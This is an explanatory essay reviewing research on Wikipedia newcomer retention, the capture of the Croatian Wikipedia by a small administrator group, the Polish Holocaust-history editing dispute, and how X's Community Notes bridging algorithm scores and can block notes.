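*Don't Bite the Newbies* looks more closely at what people do after a revert. It compares 200,000 edits that another editor had reverted, excluding those labelled as vandalism, with 200,000 that nobody had reverted, each by a different person. The researchers compared each person's activity in the four weeks after the edit with their activity in the week before it.

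In the first week, people whose edits stood became more active, by about 0.3 standard deviations, while reverted editors became less active, by about 0.1. A revert was also associated with about half the odds of still editing eight weeks later. Beginners took longer to recover than people with over a year's experience. Activity recovered within two weeks if the reverting editor was in their first month, but had not recovered after four weeks if that editor had been around for more than a year.

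A veteran's revert may feel more like a verdict from the whole community. A less worrying explanation, also given in the study, is that veterans are better at spotting unhelpful editors and chasing them away.

The people who stayed did better work by the study's measures. Their chance of being reverted again fell by about four percentage points, from 11%. They also added more lasting text, measured by combining how many words a person added each day with how well those words lasted. Average output on this measure rose even when people who had left were counted as producing nothing. Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl therefore judge that reverts have a positive net effect on quality work.

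Reverts can raise Wikipedia's total output even if they drive some editors away. Suppose ten people each add ten lasting words a day, 100 in all. After a round of reverts, four of them leave, and the other six learn Wikipedia's standards and add twenty lasting words each. Wikipedia now gains 120 lasting words a day from six people instead of 100 from ten. A study that found higher output and a study that found lower retention would both be right.

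But the gain covers only four weeks, and a person who leaves in the first month might have contributed for years. Some improvement would probably have happened anyway, since a revert often comes during an unusually bad week. Reverted editors also became more cautious, changing fewer words per edit and removing less of the text that had survived longest. They may have learned to respect good work, or they may have learned to leave the regulars' sentences alone. Either would reduce later reverts, but the second would not improve the articles.

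### Was Wikipedia just reaching its right size?

Another explanation for the decline is that Wikipedia needed fewer people. By 2007 it already had articles on most of the obvious subjects, and many of the easy jobs were done. *The Rise and Decline* discusses 2009 work by Suh and colleagues, who argued that growth slowed as articles became more complete and that editors then came into conflict over the remaining work.

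Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that Wikipedia had simply reached its right size. Only 14,072 articles, 0.362% of the total, had a "good" rating. Some groups were also still largely missing. In one study, women made only 9% of edits, and articles of particular interest to women were shorter.

These facts show that Wikipedia still needed work, but not that it had enough work suitable for beginners. Adding a missing town is easy, whereas improving a long article on economics may take weeks of reading. The study's data partly support the objection. Newcomers in 2009 were editing articles four times as long as those newcomers edited in 2004, and their contributions were more likely to be rejected on longer articles. A more complete encyclopedia could therefore lead to more rejection and give newcomers less reason to stay. Right-sizing is a poor defence of driving away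 good editors, but it may well explain part of the decline.

Data from other wikis help rule out some further explanations. TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill repeated much of the analysis on more than 700 of the largest wikis on Wikia, a hosting site now called Fandom, where people write about subjects such as video games and television series. The average wiki grew for three or four years and then declined. Newcomers became less likely to stay as a wiki aged, and the estimated effect of a revert on whether they stayed was very close to the estimate for Wikipedia. Edits to pages in the area usually used for rules also became less likely to last, especially when newer editors made them.

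Because these wikis started at different times, the researchers could separate a wiki's age from the calendar year. Neither the rise of Facebook or smartphones in 2007 nor anything peculiar to Wikipedia's culture can explain the general pattern. Right-sizing is still a possible explanation, because even a wiki about a television series has less left to write about as it gets older.

Evidence from the wikis also casts doubt on rejection as the main cause. Newcomers there faced far fewer reverts than on Wikipedia, and very few bots, yet the communities went through a similar rise and decline. The rejection rate stayed fairly flat for years and began to rise again only in the fourth year, about when the number of active editors tended to fall. The researchers did not sort newcomers by quality, and they warn against drawing causal conclusions. *Revisiting the 'Rise and Decline'* (Community Data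 Science Collective, 2018) says that existing work, including the research group's own, does not explain the pattern satisfactorily. The question was still open when the University of Washington (2025) described the group's later research, which found that new content rose steeply, then gradually declined after five to seven years.

### Friendlier messages, tutorials and awards

If cold treatment drives good people away, warmer treatment should keep some of them. Researchers have tested this, often by randomly choosing which newcomers receive help.

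Geiger and colleagues first tested the warnings that newcomers receive after a revert. For two weeks in 2011, the software selected one of three versions at random. The standard warning was impersonal, with instructions to practise on a test page, explain future edits and read an introduction. The second version kept these instructions, but the sender gave a username, took responsibility for the revert and invited questions. The third was personal and had no instructions.

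Of the 4,512 people who received one of these messages, only 2,451 opened it within a month. Among registered users, the personal message without instructions led to more contact with the editor who had reverted them. This gain was almost absent among unregistered users, who made up most of the sample. The message improved retention over the next three days only when it was the first one the person had received. The personal version with instructions did worse than the standard warning on short-term retention. Geiger and colleagues describe the personal messages as much more successful, but their regressions support this more strongly for contact with the reverting editor than for continued editing. Only 16 people followed the advice to use the test page.

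A sympathetic place to ask questions may help more. *Evaluating the Impact of the Wikipedia Teahouse on newcomer socialization and retention* (Morgan and Halfaker, 2018) describes a controlled experiment with the Teahouse, a help page where experienced editors answer beginners' questions. Newcomers who were invited there were more likely to keep editing, in both the short and the long term. But according to an earlier note on Wikimedia Phabricator, the project's task tracker, 47% of the invited people who visited had waited more than a week, and 31% had waited a month or more. Answers at the Teahouse can't have caused any gain in retention before these people arrived, though the invitation itself might have.

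Matias and colleagues suggested that the Teahouse result might also be a false positive, because a study that makes many comparisons is likely to find some differences by chance. *Welcome messages fail to improve newbie retention* (Bayer, 2021) reports their larger experiment on 57,084 new accounts at the French Wikipedia. Ready-made welcome messages had no significant effect on whether people edited within a week or on how much time they spent editing. Offering help from a named person made no difference. But a welcome message is a different treatment from an invitation to a help page, so both results could be correct.

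Tutorials have done no better than welcome messages. The Wikipedia Adventure turned learning to edit into a game, and people who played it liked it. Community Data Science Collective's *Adventures in onboarding new users on Wikipedia* describes a randomised trial with 1,967 accounts, of which 1,751 received an invitation and 386 played. The trial found no effect on later contributions. It gives no reason to expect a large benefit, but it could easily have missed a small one, because only about a fifth of the invited people played and the comparison group had only 216 accounts.

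The Newcomer Homepage, which gives beginners learning materials and a list of suggested edits, had a much larger test. *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage* (Warncke-Wang, Ho and colleagues, 2023) reports a controlled experiment with 244,060 accounts across 27 non-English Wikipedias. The page raised the share of people who made a first edit by 2.5 percentage points, but did not raise the share who came back. Earlier results from the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, had indicated that suggested edits did improve retention in the first week.

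Simple recognition has a better record. In an experiment on the German Wikipedia, Gallus gave some newcomers an award with no material value. The next month, 42% of recipients were active, compared with 35% of newcomers without the award, and a difference remained for a year. Nieman Lab reports a trial of Wikipedia's "thanks" button in which a single thank-you increased retention by two percentage points, such as from 11% to 13% on the Arabic edition. The thanks did not increase the time people spent editing. The newcomers in the German trial were unusually likely to stay even without an award, so an award might do less for people whose first edit was just reverted.

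MoodBar, a feature that asked newcomers how their editing was going and let experienced editors reply, also slightly increased retention. Personal attention therefore seems to work better than automated guidance, but promising it may not be enough, as the failed offer of help on the French Wikipedia shows.

### Who benefits from a mentor

English Wikipedia now assigns a volunteer mentor to every new account. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (Zhou, Chen and Budak, 2026) examined the first questions that 34,073 newcomers asked their mentors between May 2021 and April 2026. About 77% received a reply, usually within hours.

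Directly comparing newcomers who did and didn't receive a reply is misleading because mentors tend to answer the more promising ones. The researchers estimated each newcomer's chance of a reply from 164 characteristics recorded beforehand, including editing history and the wording of the question. They divided the newcomers into ten groups with similar chances, compared the editing of those with and without a reply in each group, and averaged the differences. For newcomers without a reply, they started measuring editing after a delay drawn from the waiting times of those who received one.

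Of the 25,760 newcomers who received a reply, 22.2% edited an article within 14 days, compared with an estimated 20.3% had they received none. This adjusted difference of 1.8 percentage points, well below the raw difference of 4.6, amounts to about 470 extra people editing. They mostly made changes that others kept, so the replies did not just create more work for people who revert bad edits.

The result depends on when measurement starts. When it started at the same moment for both groups, the estimate fell to 0.8 or 0.9 points, with a margin of error that included zero. Those designs should give smaller estimates because they count some editing from before the reply or treat people who received a late reply as unanswered. Even so, a modest hidden difference between the groups could explain the main result. Such a difference is possible because mentors, though assigned at random, don't choose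 at random which questions to answer.

The effect of a reply depended on what the newcomer asked. Replies raised the share who edited by 3.4 percentage points both for questions about rules and for questions that mentioned the newcomer's own edits, and by 2.4 points for specific questions about how to do something. They had no detectable effect on newcomers who did not know what to work on. In 54 cases that the researchers read closely, people who kept editing had more often received the answer in the reply itself than a link to a help page. Beginners who are reverted for breaking a rule need the kind of explanation that seems to help most.

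The benefit was mostly short-lived. Later in the first year after a reply, the only difference that was still significant after correction for multiple tests was a 1.5-percentage-point increase in the share of newcomers who edited at least once in the second half of the year. Replies did not significantly increase the share who became very active, making at least 100 edits in a 30-day period. These results suggest that mentoring keeps a few more casual contributors but does little to enlarge the small group of editors who do most of the work.

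Retention remains low. Among the newcomers whom Zhou and colleagues could follow for a year, 21–23% edited an article in the first month, under 10% in the second and about 3% in the twelfth. Of those who asked a mentor for help and got a reply, 11.7% edited an article between two and six months later, the same figure that *The Rise and Decline* gives for desirable newcomers in early 2007 over a similar period. The match is partly luck, because only one of the groups was made up of people who had asked for help, but it gives no sign of a recovery. Wikipedia's present total of more than 250,000 active editors a month doesn't show whether there has been one, because it covers all language editions and the 2007 peak of 56,400 was for English alone.

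## When a small group controls a whole wiki

Appealing against an article's regular editors helps only if the people who hear the appeal are independent of those editors. Each of Wikipedia's more than 300 language editions writes its own rules and chooses its own administrators, and some editions have only about 40 active editors. In a community that small, the same people may control both the articles and the appeals.

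To control a whole wiki, a small group needs a few official positions. Administrators can block accounts, bureaucrats can appoint or remove administrators, and checkusers can see the internet addresses behind accounts, which helps them catch people who vote several times under different names. If friends hold all these positions, they can block critics to stop them from voting and appoint another friend when an administrator leaves. Complaints about false accounts go to a checkuser they chose. They also decide what the rules mean, so they can call an accusation of bias a violation and block whoever made it.

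### Administrators' power as wikis grow

The sociologist Robert Michels argued in the early twentieth century that as a voluntary organization grows, a small group of early leaders takes control and begins to pursue its own interests. He called this the "iron law of oligarchy." In *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, Shaw and Hill (2014) tested this idea on 683 of the largest wikis on Wikia, using every edit from the site's founding in 2004 to April 2010. They treated administrators as the leaders and estimated how their behavior changed as the number of registered contributors rose.

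Larger wikis were less likely to appoint new administrators. The odds of an appointment were 19% lower for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the number of contributors. If this is the natural logarithm, a wiki with ten times as many contributors would have about 38% lower odds of appointing anyone in a given week.

Administrators on larger wikis also made more of the edits to administrative pages and reverted more edits by experienced contributors, after allowing for the total number of edits of each kind. Shaw and Hill report that a 1% increase in accounts was associated with a 3% increase in administrators' administrative edits and a 5% increase in these reverts. Those rates can't hold over large increases, since doubling a wiki's accounts would multiply the reverts by about thirty, so the direction of the results is more informative than their size.

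The reverts are the most relevant result, because experienced contributors are rarely vandals and usually know the rules. But Shaw and Hill didn't judge whether the reverted edits were good, and larger wikis may simply have more disagreements between experienced people. A growing wiki also may not need new administrators if the existing ones can keep up. The study is good evidence that early leaders tend to keep their power. It doesn't show capture, because it doesn't test whether those leaders overruled people who had better evidence or made the articles worse. Shaw and Hill also note that some of the wikis looked more democratic than others.

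### How one group ran the Croatian Wikipedia

The Croatian Wikipedia began in 2003. Its founders became much less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators took over. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) reconstructs what happened next from 15 interviews, mostly with editors of the Croatian and Serbian editions and with people who work across all of Wikipedia.

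The researchers did not name the leading administrators. "Admin 1" was for a time practically the only active bureaucrat, and contributors could rise only through personal ties to the inner group. "Admin 2" set up private channels, particularly on Discord and Telegram. A former editor said the group agreed on its positions in private and then presented them on the wiki as more or less unanimous. A steward, an elected volunteer with powers across all editions, said Admin 2 also installed friendly administrators and two checkusers, one of whom eventually fabricated evidence about accounts.

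The group commonly used false accounts to win administrator elections. The edition had no written policy on blocking, and its page about administrators did not explain how to remove one. Administrators still cited rules when it suited them. One said that pointing out the site's far-right bias was hate speech and blocked an editor for it. Another editor, who wrote about LGBT subjects, said administrators repeatedly deleted their additions over technicalities of language or style.

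The best-documented effect on content is in the article about Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by the Ustaše, the Croatian fascists who governed a Nazi puppet state from 1941 to 1945. Between 2017 and 2020, the Croatian article called Jasenovac a "collection and labor camp", while the English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp. The Croatian article also gave known deniers' much lower victim estimates the same weight as the work of professional historians.

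The Wikimedia Foundation's 2021 assessment concluded that the group had de facto control of the site from 2011 to 2020. The group appeared to consist of "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies", according to The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*.

Editors complained outside the Croatian edition, opening at least three requests for comment on Meta-Wiki, where volunteers discuss matters that concern more than one edition. The Foundation's assessment, quoted at length in The Signpost (2021), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, refers to the "evident failure" of this system and the lack of an adequate alternative. Volunteers eventually ended the group's control anyway. By 2020, many of the administrators had lost their positions and the worst offenders could no longer edit Wikipedia at all. The Foundation banned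 one administrator, but it published its assessment only in June 2021, after volunteers had done most of the work.

This case meets all three tests for capture. Removing the group changed what people could write. One editor told Kharazian and colleagues that the new administrators welcomed an article on minority languages in Croatia that would have been "impossible" before. Outsiders with good evidence had failed for years because the people they accused could block them and global appeals had no effect. The articles were also bad by standards the group did not control, including the judgment of Croatian historians.

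The account of how the group worked internally is less reliable, because it comes mostly from the group's opponents. The researchers contacted two former administrators who were said to have played key roles, but neither responded.

### Why the neighboring editions fared better

Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian are national varieties of one language, and each has its own Wikipedia. A fourth edition, Serbo-Croatian, is for speakers of all of them. The Foundation partly blamed the split into national editions for the takeover of the Croatian one. Kharazian and colleagues find this explanation incomplete, because the Serbian and Bosnian editions are national too, and no group took them over completely.

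The table compares the four editions. The figures for editors and readers are monthly averages from 2016 onwards.

| Edition | Articles | Active editors | Devices used to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 662,000 | 318 | 4 million |
| Croatian | 213,000 | 181 | 4 million |
| Serbo-Croatian | 457,000 | 40 | 2 million |
| Bosnian | 90,000 | 44 | 1 million |

Kharazian and colleagues propose, based on the interviews, that a wiki is most at risk when it is valuable to control, closed to new leaders and run through personal ties instead of formal rules.

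A wiki's value to a group seeking control depends on how many readers it has and how strongly national stories appeal to them. The Bosnian edition had few readers. The Serbo-Croatian edition had no national audience, and a Serbian editor called it "a place for outcasts". Twice as many devices visited it as visited the Bosnian edition, although one interviewee thought it had the fewest readers of the four. Its lack of a national audience therefore probably explains its low value better than its size does.

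The Croatian and Serbian editions were about equally attractive, so they must have turned out differently because of how people ran them. A founder of the Serbian edition recalled making anyone who stayed and edited for a month an administrator, and anyone who stayed for two months a bureaucrat. This spread power among people who disagreed with each other, though it might seem to invite a takeover. Another editor described the Serbian community as split about evenly between liberals and right-wingers. On the Croatian edition, the inner group decided who could join it.

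The Serbian edition also had written procedures for removing administrators. Voters in administrator elections needed an account at least three months old and some recent edits, which made it harder to win with fake accounts. A local charity, Wikimedia Serbia, drew outside attention to the project, although such charities do not usually get involved in article content.

The explanation is plausible, but one captured edition is not enough to show which of these differences mattered most. The Serbian edition also had nearly twice as many active editors, partly because Serbian has more native speakers (about 7.3 million against 4.9 million) and perhaps partly because of the capture itself. Interviewees said that many editors left the Croatian edition because of its hostile atmosphere. The missing rules could also be a result of the capture as well as a cause, because people who control a wiki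 have little reason to write rules that limit their own power. The lack of openness is stronger evidence, since it seems to have begun well before 2011. However, all the interviews took place in 2022, when the outcome was already known.

Whether the Bosnian edition escaped capture is also uncertain. In March 2021, a group of Bosnian historians and political scientists began adding material from academic sources to it. Administrators deleted much of their work, sometimes within seconds, according to Al Jazeera's *Are Croat nationalists pushing a political agenda on Wikipedia?*. This is the scholars' account, but it fits what one would expect under capture. Kharazian and colleagues recruited local editors only from the Croatian and Serbian editions, so their interviews are weak evidence about the Bosnian one.

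Editors on the Azerbaijani Wikipedia made similar complaints, reporting that a few people made important decisions in WhatsApp and Facebook groups and misused blocks. The global request for comment closed in 2019 with one administrator removed, and a steward acknowledged that the problems went deeper. In 2021, the Wikimedia Foundation itself banned several administrators of the Chinese edition after an internal investigation.

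### The dispute over Holocaust history in Poland

A small group would find it much harder to take over the English Wikipedia, which has far more editors and older institutions, but it might still control a subject. In *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust*, Grabowski and Klein (2023) accuse 11 current and former editors of promoting a Polish nationalist version of the Holocaust. The two historians examined 25 articles and nearly 300 talk pages, noticeboards and other related pages, and concluded that the articles played down Polish antisemitism, exaggerated how much Poles had done to rescue Jews and blamed Jews for their own persecution.

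Some of the errors are clear-cut. For fifteen years, an article claimed that the Germans had killed 200,000 people, mostly non-Jewish Poles, at a camp in Warsaw. Another said that the Germans had executed thousands of Poles solely for saving Jews. Research from the 1980s and 1990s put the number of such executions at about 800, and historians have since lowered it.

It is harder to show that the accused editors kept such errors in place. They had written 67% of the article on the history of the Jews in Poland, but that shows only that authorship was concentrated. A vote in August 2021 is stronger evidence. The editor François Robere wanted to add three sentences about a new Polish law that made it harder for Holocaust survivors to reclaim property. Of the 18 editors who responded to a request for comment, 11 opposed the addition, including six of the accused. Without those six, there would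 have been five opponents and at most seven supporters, so the group may well have decided the result.

In other disputes, outsiders won in the end. In 2019, editors fought over a sentence that misrepresented a historian's research on the return of Jewish property. One of them asked an administrator for help, but the administrator removed only the historian's name and left the misleading claim. Other editors had to correct it twice more before the correction stood. For seven years, Wikipedia's biography of the historian Antony Polonsky included another academic's attack on him that a journal had rejected. An editor then got it removed by citing Wikipedia's strict policy on living people. But overturning the group's decisions took more time than most volunteers have.

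The accused editors reject the charge. One of them, Volunteer Marek, denied distorting the Holocaust, being a right-wing Polish nationalist or belonging to any conspiracy, JTA reported in *Wikipedia's 'Supreme Court' tackles alleged conspiracy to distort articles on Holocaust*. The fullest reply came two years later from the communications scholar Piotr Konieczny, whom Grabowski and Klein identify as the editor Piotrus. In *Fake news, an internet troll, and a conspiracy theory*, Konieczny (2025) accepts that Wikipedia's coverage of the Holocaust contains errors, but argues that there is no convincing evidence that most of them are intentional or the work of the people accused. He also argues that the charges repeat a story told by a volunteer whom Wikimedia had banned. The journal invited readers to respond, so the academic argument was still open in 2025.

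Grabowski and Klein's own footnotes give Konieczny some support. They trace the claim about thousands of executions to an unregistered editor and to another editor who is not among the eleven. Klein also told JTA that the historians had made no assumptions about the editors' motives or politics, but the essay calls the distortion intentional and describes the editors as having "a Polish nationalist bent".

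The evidence of coordination is stronger, at least for the past. In 2009, a leak revealed that several of the accused had used a private mailing list to support one another in disputes and revert edits they disliked. Piotrus lost his administrator position, and he and Volunteer Marek were temporarily banned from editing articles about Eastern Europe. Grabowski and Klein suspect that private coordination continued. Apart from one case in 2021, when Piotrus sought votes from editors of the Polish Wikipedia, their evidence is mainly how quickly the editors turned up at the same articles.

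### What the Arbitration Committee decided

The Arbitration Committee voted nine to one in February 2023 to examine the dispute. Nobody had formally asked it to, and according to JTA, no one could remember it opening a case this way before. It considered only how editors had behaved and did not rule on the history. Bri (2023) reports in *Final decision in "World War II and the history of Jews in Poland"* that the committee found both exemplary efforts to reach consensus and behavior that fell short of community standards.

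Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee banned three editors from the subject, with a right to appeal after a year, according to the closing notice on its noticeboard. The bans covered Volunteer Marek and an ally who had disruptively defended him and Piotrus, as well as François Robere, who had been on the other side. The Committee also reminded Piotrus that he had used private communication disruptively in the past and should be careful with it.

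During the case, the Committee also blocked GizzyCatBella as a second account of Jacurek, an editor blocked since 2011. Both names are on Grabowski and Klein's list, so the eleven accused were at most ten people. GizzyCatBella had also cast one of the eleven votes against Robere's addition in 2021, so the result included a vote from someone who was not allowed to edit.

Konieczny says the Wikipedia community largely dismissed the charges. Klein took the outcome to mean "There's no problem with falsifying the past; just be nice about it", as quoted in The Forward's *Wikipedia disciplines editors in Holocaust distortion dispute*. But the committee did not judge the articles, so its decision neither clears them nor proves that the banned editors falsified anything. Grabowski and Klein's evidence remains the main outside check on the articles' quality. It shows that there were serious errors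 and that a group of editors sometimes prevailed by outnumbering its opponents. Because outsiders also won some disputes, it does not show that the group controlled the whole subject.

The Committee's most useful remedy may be a new rule on sources, which replaced a weaker one from 2019. If an editor removes a source that is not a peer-reviewed article, an academic book from a reputable publisher or an article from a reputable institution, nobody may put it back without first getting consensus. This prevents several allies from restoring a weak source simply by outnumbering the editor who removed it, as they could in an ordinary edit war.

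The allies can still outvote that person in the consensus discussion. They can also use the rule to remove good journalism. Editors also have to agree on which institutions are reputable, which is difficult on this subject because Grabowski and Klein regard Poland's state historical institute as partisan.

Joe Roe, who served on the Committee in 2019 and 2020, told JTA that he would prefer to send politically charged content disputes to a body of outside experts. He acknowledged that this is not a popular view among Wikipedia's volunteers.

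## How Community Notes decides which notes to show

The first version of Community Notes showed a note once 84% of its ratings were favourable, whoever gave them. A group could therefore get a note shown by outnumbering everyone else, whereas on Wikipedia a group of editors can keep a correction out by outnumbering the person who made it. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) cites researchers who had warned that coordinated raters could abuse the 84% rule. Twitter, where Wojcik and colleagues worked, replaced the rule with their bridging algorithm on 28 February 2022.

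### The scoring model

The algorithm counts a rating of helpful as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0. It then predicts each rating with this formula:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the overall leniency of all raters, and iᵤ is the extra leniency of rater u, which is positive if they approve of more notes than most people do. The helpfulness of note n is iₙ, the approval that remains after accounting for the other terms. The rater's viewpoint, fᵤ, and the note's slant, fₙ, are positions on a single line with zero in the middle. Their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. If a note has a slant of +0.5, the formula adds 0.5 for a rater at +1 and subtracts 0.5 for a rater at −1.

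Recommender systems use the same kind of model to show people things that suit their tastes. Community Notes instead uses it to estimate how much of a note's approval comes from shared viewpoints, then sets that part aside and judges the note on its intercept, iₙ.

The algorithm infers the raters' camps from their ratings. It starts with rough guesses for all the numbers, compares the predictions with the actual ratings, and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to minimize the sum of the squared errors, a method called least squares. Raters end up close together if they judge the same notes alike and far apart if they regularly disagree. Which camp gets the positive numbers is arbitrary. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, fitted the model to 212.9 million ratings of 2.3 million notes in about three hours on one graphics processor.

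*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a basic rule under which X shows a note if its helpfulness score, iₙ, is above 0.4 and its slant score, fₙ, is between −0.5 and +0.5.

### Why 80% approval can beat 90%

Suppose μ is 0.17 and the raters form two camps, one at +1 and the other at −1. Suppose also, to keep the arithmetic simple, that all raters are equally lenient, so iᵤ is zero.

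Five people from each camp rate Note A, and four of the five approve in both camps. The average rating is 0.8 in each, so the best fit has to satisfy two equations:

0.17 + iₙ + fₙ = 0.8 and 0.17 + iₙ − fₙ = 0.8

The solution is iₙ = 0.63 and fₙ = 0. Note A passes both thresholds, and X shows it.

Note B also has ten ratings. Nine people in the first camp approve of it, and the only rater from the second camp rejects it. The averages are now 1 and 0:

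0.17 + iₙ + fₙ = 1 and 0.17 + iₙ − fₙ = 0

This gives iₙ = 0.33 and fₙ = 0.5, so Note B fails both tests and stays hidden, although 90% of its raters approved. The old 84% rule would have shown Note B and hidden Note A.

These equations use only the average rating in each camp, so a larger camp can't win just by having more raters. If five raters from the second camp had rejected Note B instead of one, the result would be the same.

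### When one camp has not rated the note

Least squares alone can't score every note. If the same nine people approve of a note and nobody from the other camp rates it, any iₙ and fₙ that add up to 0.83 fit the ratings perfectly, so we can't tell whether the note is very helpful or only pleases one side.

Regularisation resolves this by adding a penalty for large numbers. In the version that Andreou and Sirivianos took from X's code, the penalty is 0.15 times the square of each iᵤ and iₙ, and 0.03 times the square of each fᵤ and fₙ. The penalty for helpfulness is thus five times the penalty for slant of the same size, so the explanation of one-sided approval with the lowest penalty is mostly slant. With the raters' positions held fixed, the nine approvals give iₙ = 0.14 and fₙ = 0.69. Ninety more approvals from the same camp would hardly change either number.

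The limit on slant matters more when a camp's views are milder. If the nine raters were at +0.4 instead of +1, iₙ would be high enough at 0.46, but the note would still be hidden because fₙ would be 0.91, which is over the limit.

The penalty for a note stays the same however many ratings it has, while the prediction errors add up with each rating, so regularisation pulls notes with few ratings more strongly toward zero. For a note that both camps support, the effect is small after the first few ratings. Regularisation would lower the score of a note with a single approval from a neutral rater from 0.83 to 0.72, but it lowers the score of Note A, which has ten ratings, only from 0.63 to 0.62.

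Raters with little history also end up near zero, because the algorithm has too little evidence to place them in a camp. Andreou and Sirivianos warn that random errors in these estimates matter more for notes rated mainly by such people.

Community Notes limits this problem by requiring minimum numbers of ratings. A note needs at least five ratings before it can receive a status, and a person's ratings count only after they have rated at least ten notes, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026). The second requirement excludes many people, since more than a quarter of raters had not rated ten notes by March 2025, according to *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025).

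A low publication rate can result from a shortage of raters rather than disagreement among them. In Andreou and Sirivianos's data, X published 7.8% of notes in Greek script, compared with 10.9% of all notes. But Greek notes typically get about half as many ratings. After adjusting for this, they estimate the Greek rate at 11.7%, so the shortfall seems to come from too few ratings and not from the scoring rule.

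### The filter on raters

The algorithm also removes raters who often disagree with the final outcomes. It scores the notes using all eligible raters, compares each rater's ratings with the results, then scores the notes again without the raters who agreed too rarely. According to *Community Notes by X*, an explanation on the forum LessWrong, raters must match the final outcome about two-thirds of the time.

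A September 2024 copy of X's documentation gives the formula for *contributor scores* as (s − 10h) ÷ t. Here t is the number of valid ratings a person has made, s is the number of those that matched the note's final status, and h is the number of times the person rated a note helpful when other raters had strongly marked it as harassment or abuse. A rating is valid only if the person made it before they could have known the final status, so people can't improve their score by rating notes whose outcome is already public.

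For example, a person with 21 matches in 30 valid ratings scores 0.70, and their ratings continue to count. With 19 matches, the score is 0.63 and the person's ratings no longer count. One approval of an abusive note would reduce the first person's score to 0.37.

This filter removes people who rate at random or reject everything. It also removes people who are right when most raters are wrong, because it compares their ratings with the outcome rather than the facts. It depends on most raters being honest. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, the filter failed once about 12% of raters consistently voted down helpful notes, because those raters had shifted the consensus it relies on.

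### What X has added

De and colleagues ran X's official code from May 2026 and found that the original model is still at its core, including for notes that Grok drafts. But X now scores notes in more than one phase and has added other checks. Andreou and Sirivianos list separate models for particular topics and for groups of raters, minimum numbers of helpful ratings, and filters based on the reasons raters tick when they judge a note.

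The basic formula nevertheless predicts X's decisions well. Andreou and Sirivianos compared notes that X had published with notes it had marked Not Helpful. If one note is drawn at random from each group, the published one has the higher iₙ 99.3% of the time. This falls to 88.0% when the comparison includes the many notes that never received a verdict. The additional checks, or a lack of ratings, probably matter most for those notes.

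### One camp cannot publish alone, but it can block

Bridging is a good defence against capture by a majority, because a camp that holds most of the accounts cannot publish its own notes unless some of its usual opponents agree. There is also some evidence that the change in 2022 made rating less partisan. Bertani and colleagues compared the eight months before the change with the seven months after it, using data on 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors. One measure of how cleanly contributors split into two opposing groups, based on how they rated each other's notes, fell from 0.74 to 0.65. The result was similar among contributors who had been there throughout, so newcomers do not explain it.

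At the same time, the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%. Bertani and colleagues suggest that newcomers, whose ratings must match notes' final outcomes before they can write notes themselves, may find it easier to spot a flaw in a bad note than to check the sources of a good one. Ten independent evaluators gave higher average scores to a sample of notes from after the switch, but the difference was not statistically significant. The platform was also changing in other ways, so the study cannot show that the algorithm caused any of these differences.

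Because it required agreement, the new rule also decided fewer cases than a majority rule would have. Either camp can now keep a note hidden by withholding its approval. In the two-camp example, iₙ exceeds 0.4 only if the average of the two camps' approval rates is above 57%. If 80% of one camp approves, more than 34% of the other must also approve. If three of Note A's four approvers in one camp had rejected it instead, its score would have been 0.33 and nobody outside the program would have seen it.

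A camp that opposes a note can keep the note's score even lower by not rating it than by rejecting it. Nine approvals from one camp gave a score of 0.14 when nobody in the other camp rated the note, but about 0.33 when one member of the other camp objected. The objection gives the algorithm some evidence of what that camp thinks.

The rater filter probably does little to discourage people from blocking notes this way. It compares ratings with final verdicts, and a note that stays at "Needs More Ratings" has no verdict, so people who succeed in blocking one should not lose points.

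Contributors wrote fifty notes to correct a false rumour that Spencer Pratt, a candidate in the June 2026 Los Angeles mayoral election, had received none of the 24,000 votes in a batch of ballots. X showed none of the notes, DiResta reports in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*. DiResta attributes this to raters failing to agree even on facts that anyone could verify. Having so many notes on one claim may also have left each with fewer ratings.

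This happened in other cases too. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared notes about four elections with all notes from the same weeks, counting only notes that call a post misleading.

| Election | Election notes that became Helpful | All notes that became Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

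Notes about scams and impersonation, which almost everyone dislikes, reached 39%. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that the system, by design, moderates polarising content too little. These percentages don't establish how many of the hidden election notes were accurate, because the researchers did not check them, and people may write worse notes during a campaign. But the rule will hide a note that divides the camps sharply enough, even if the note is true.

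Jay Baxter, one of the algorithm's developers, defends this in an interview, *the making of community notes*. Baxter argues that a note may not change anyone's mind, and so has limited use, if people who usually disagree can't agree on it. Baxter adds that notes do appear on very divisive subjects when the point is objective, for example that a video of a bombing is two years old. The argument is reasonable for committed partisans, but many readers of a post are neither partisans nor raters, and an accurate note might help them even if one side rejects it.

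A large camp can block a note without a small group controlling the system. But because around ten ratings can decide a note, a handful of people may in practice decide for a whole camp.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that X itself determines how much polarising content goes without a note, openly through its thresholds and indirectly through the strength of its regularisation.

### Is one line enough?

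X also decides how many kinds of disagreement the algorithm can recognise. It currently recognises only one, because it places every rater and note on a single dimension. X explains in its documentation that it uses one dimension "to avoid overfitting" (a more complex model might fit chance patterns in the data). The company expects to add dimensions as the data grow.

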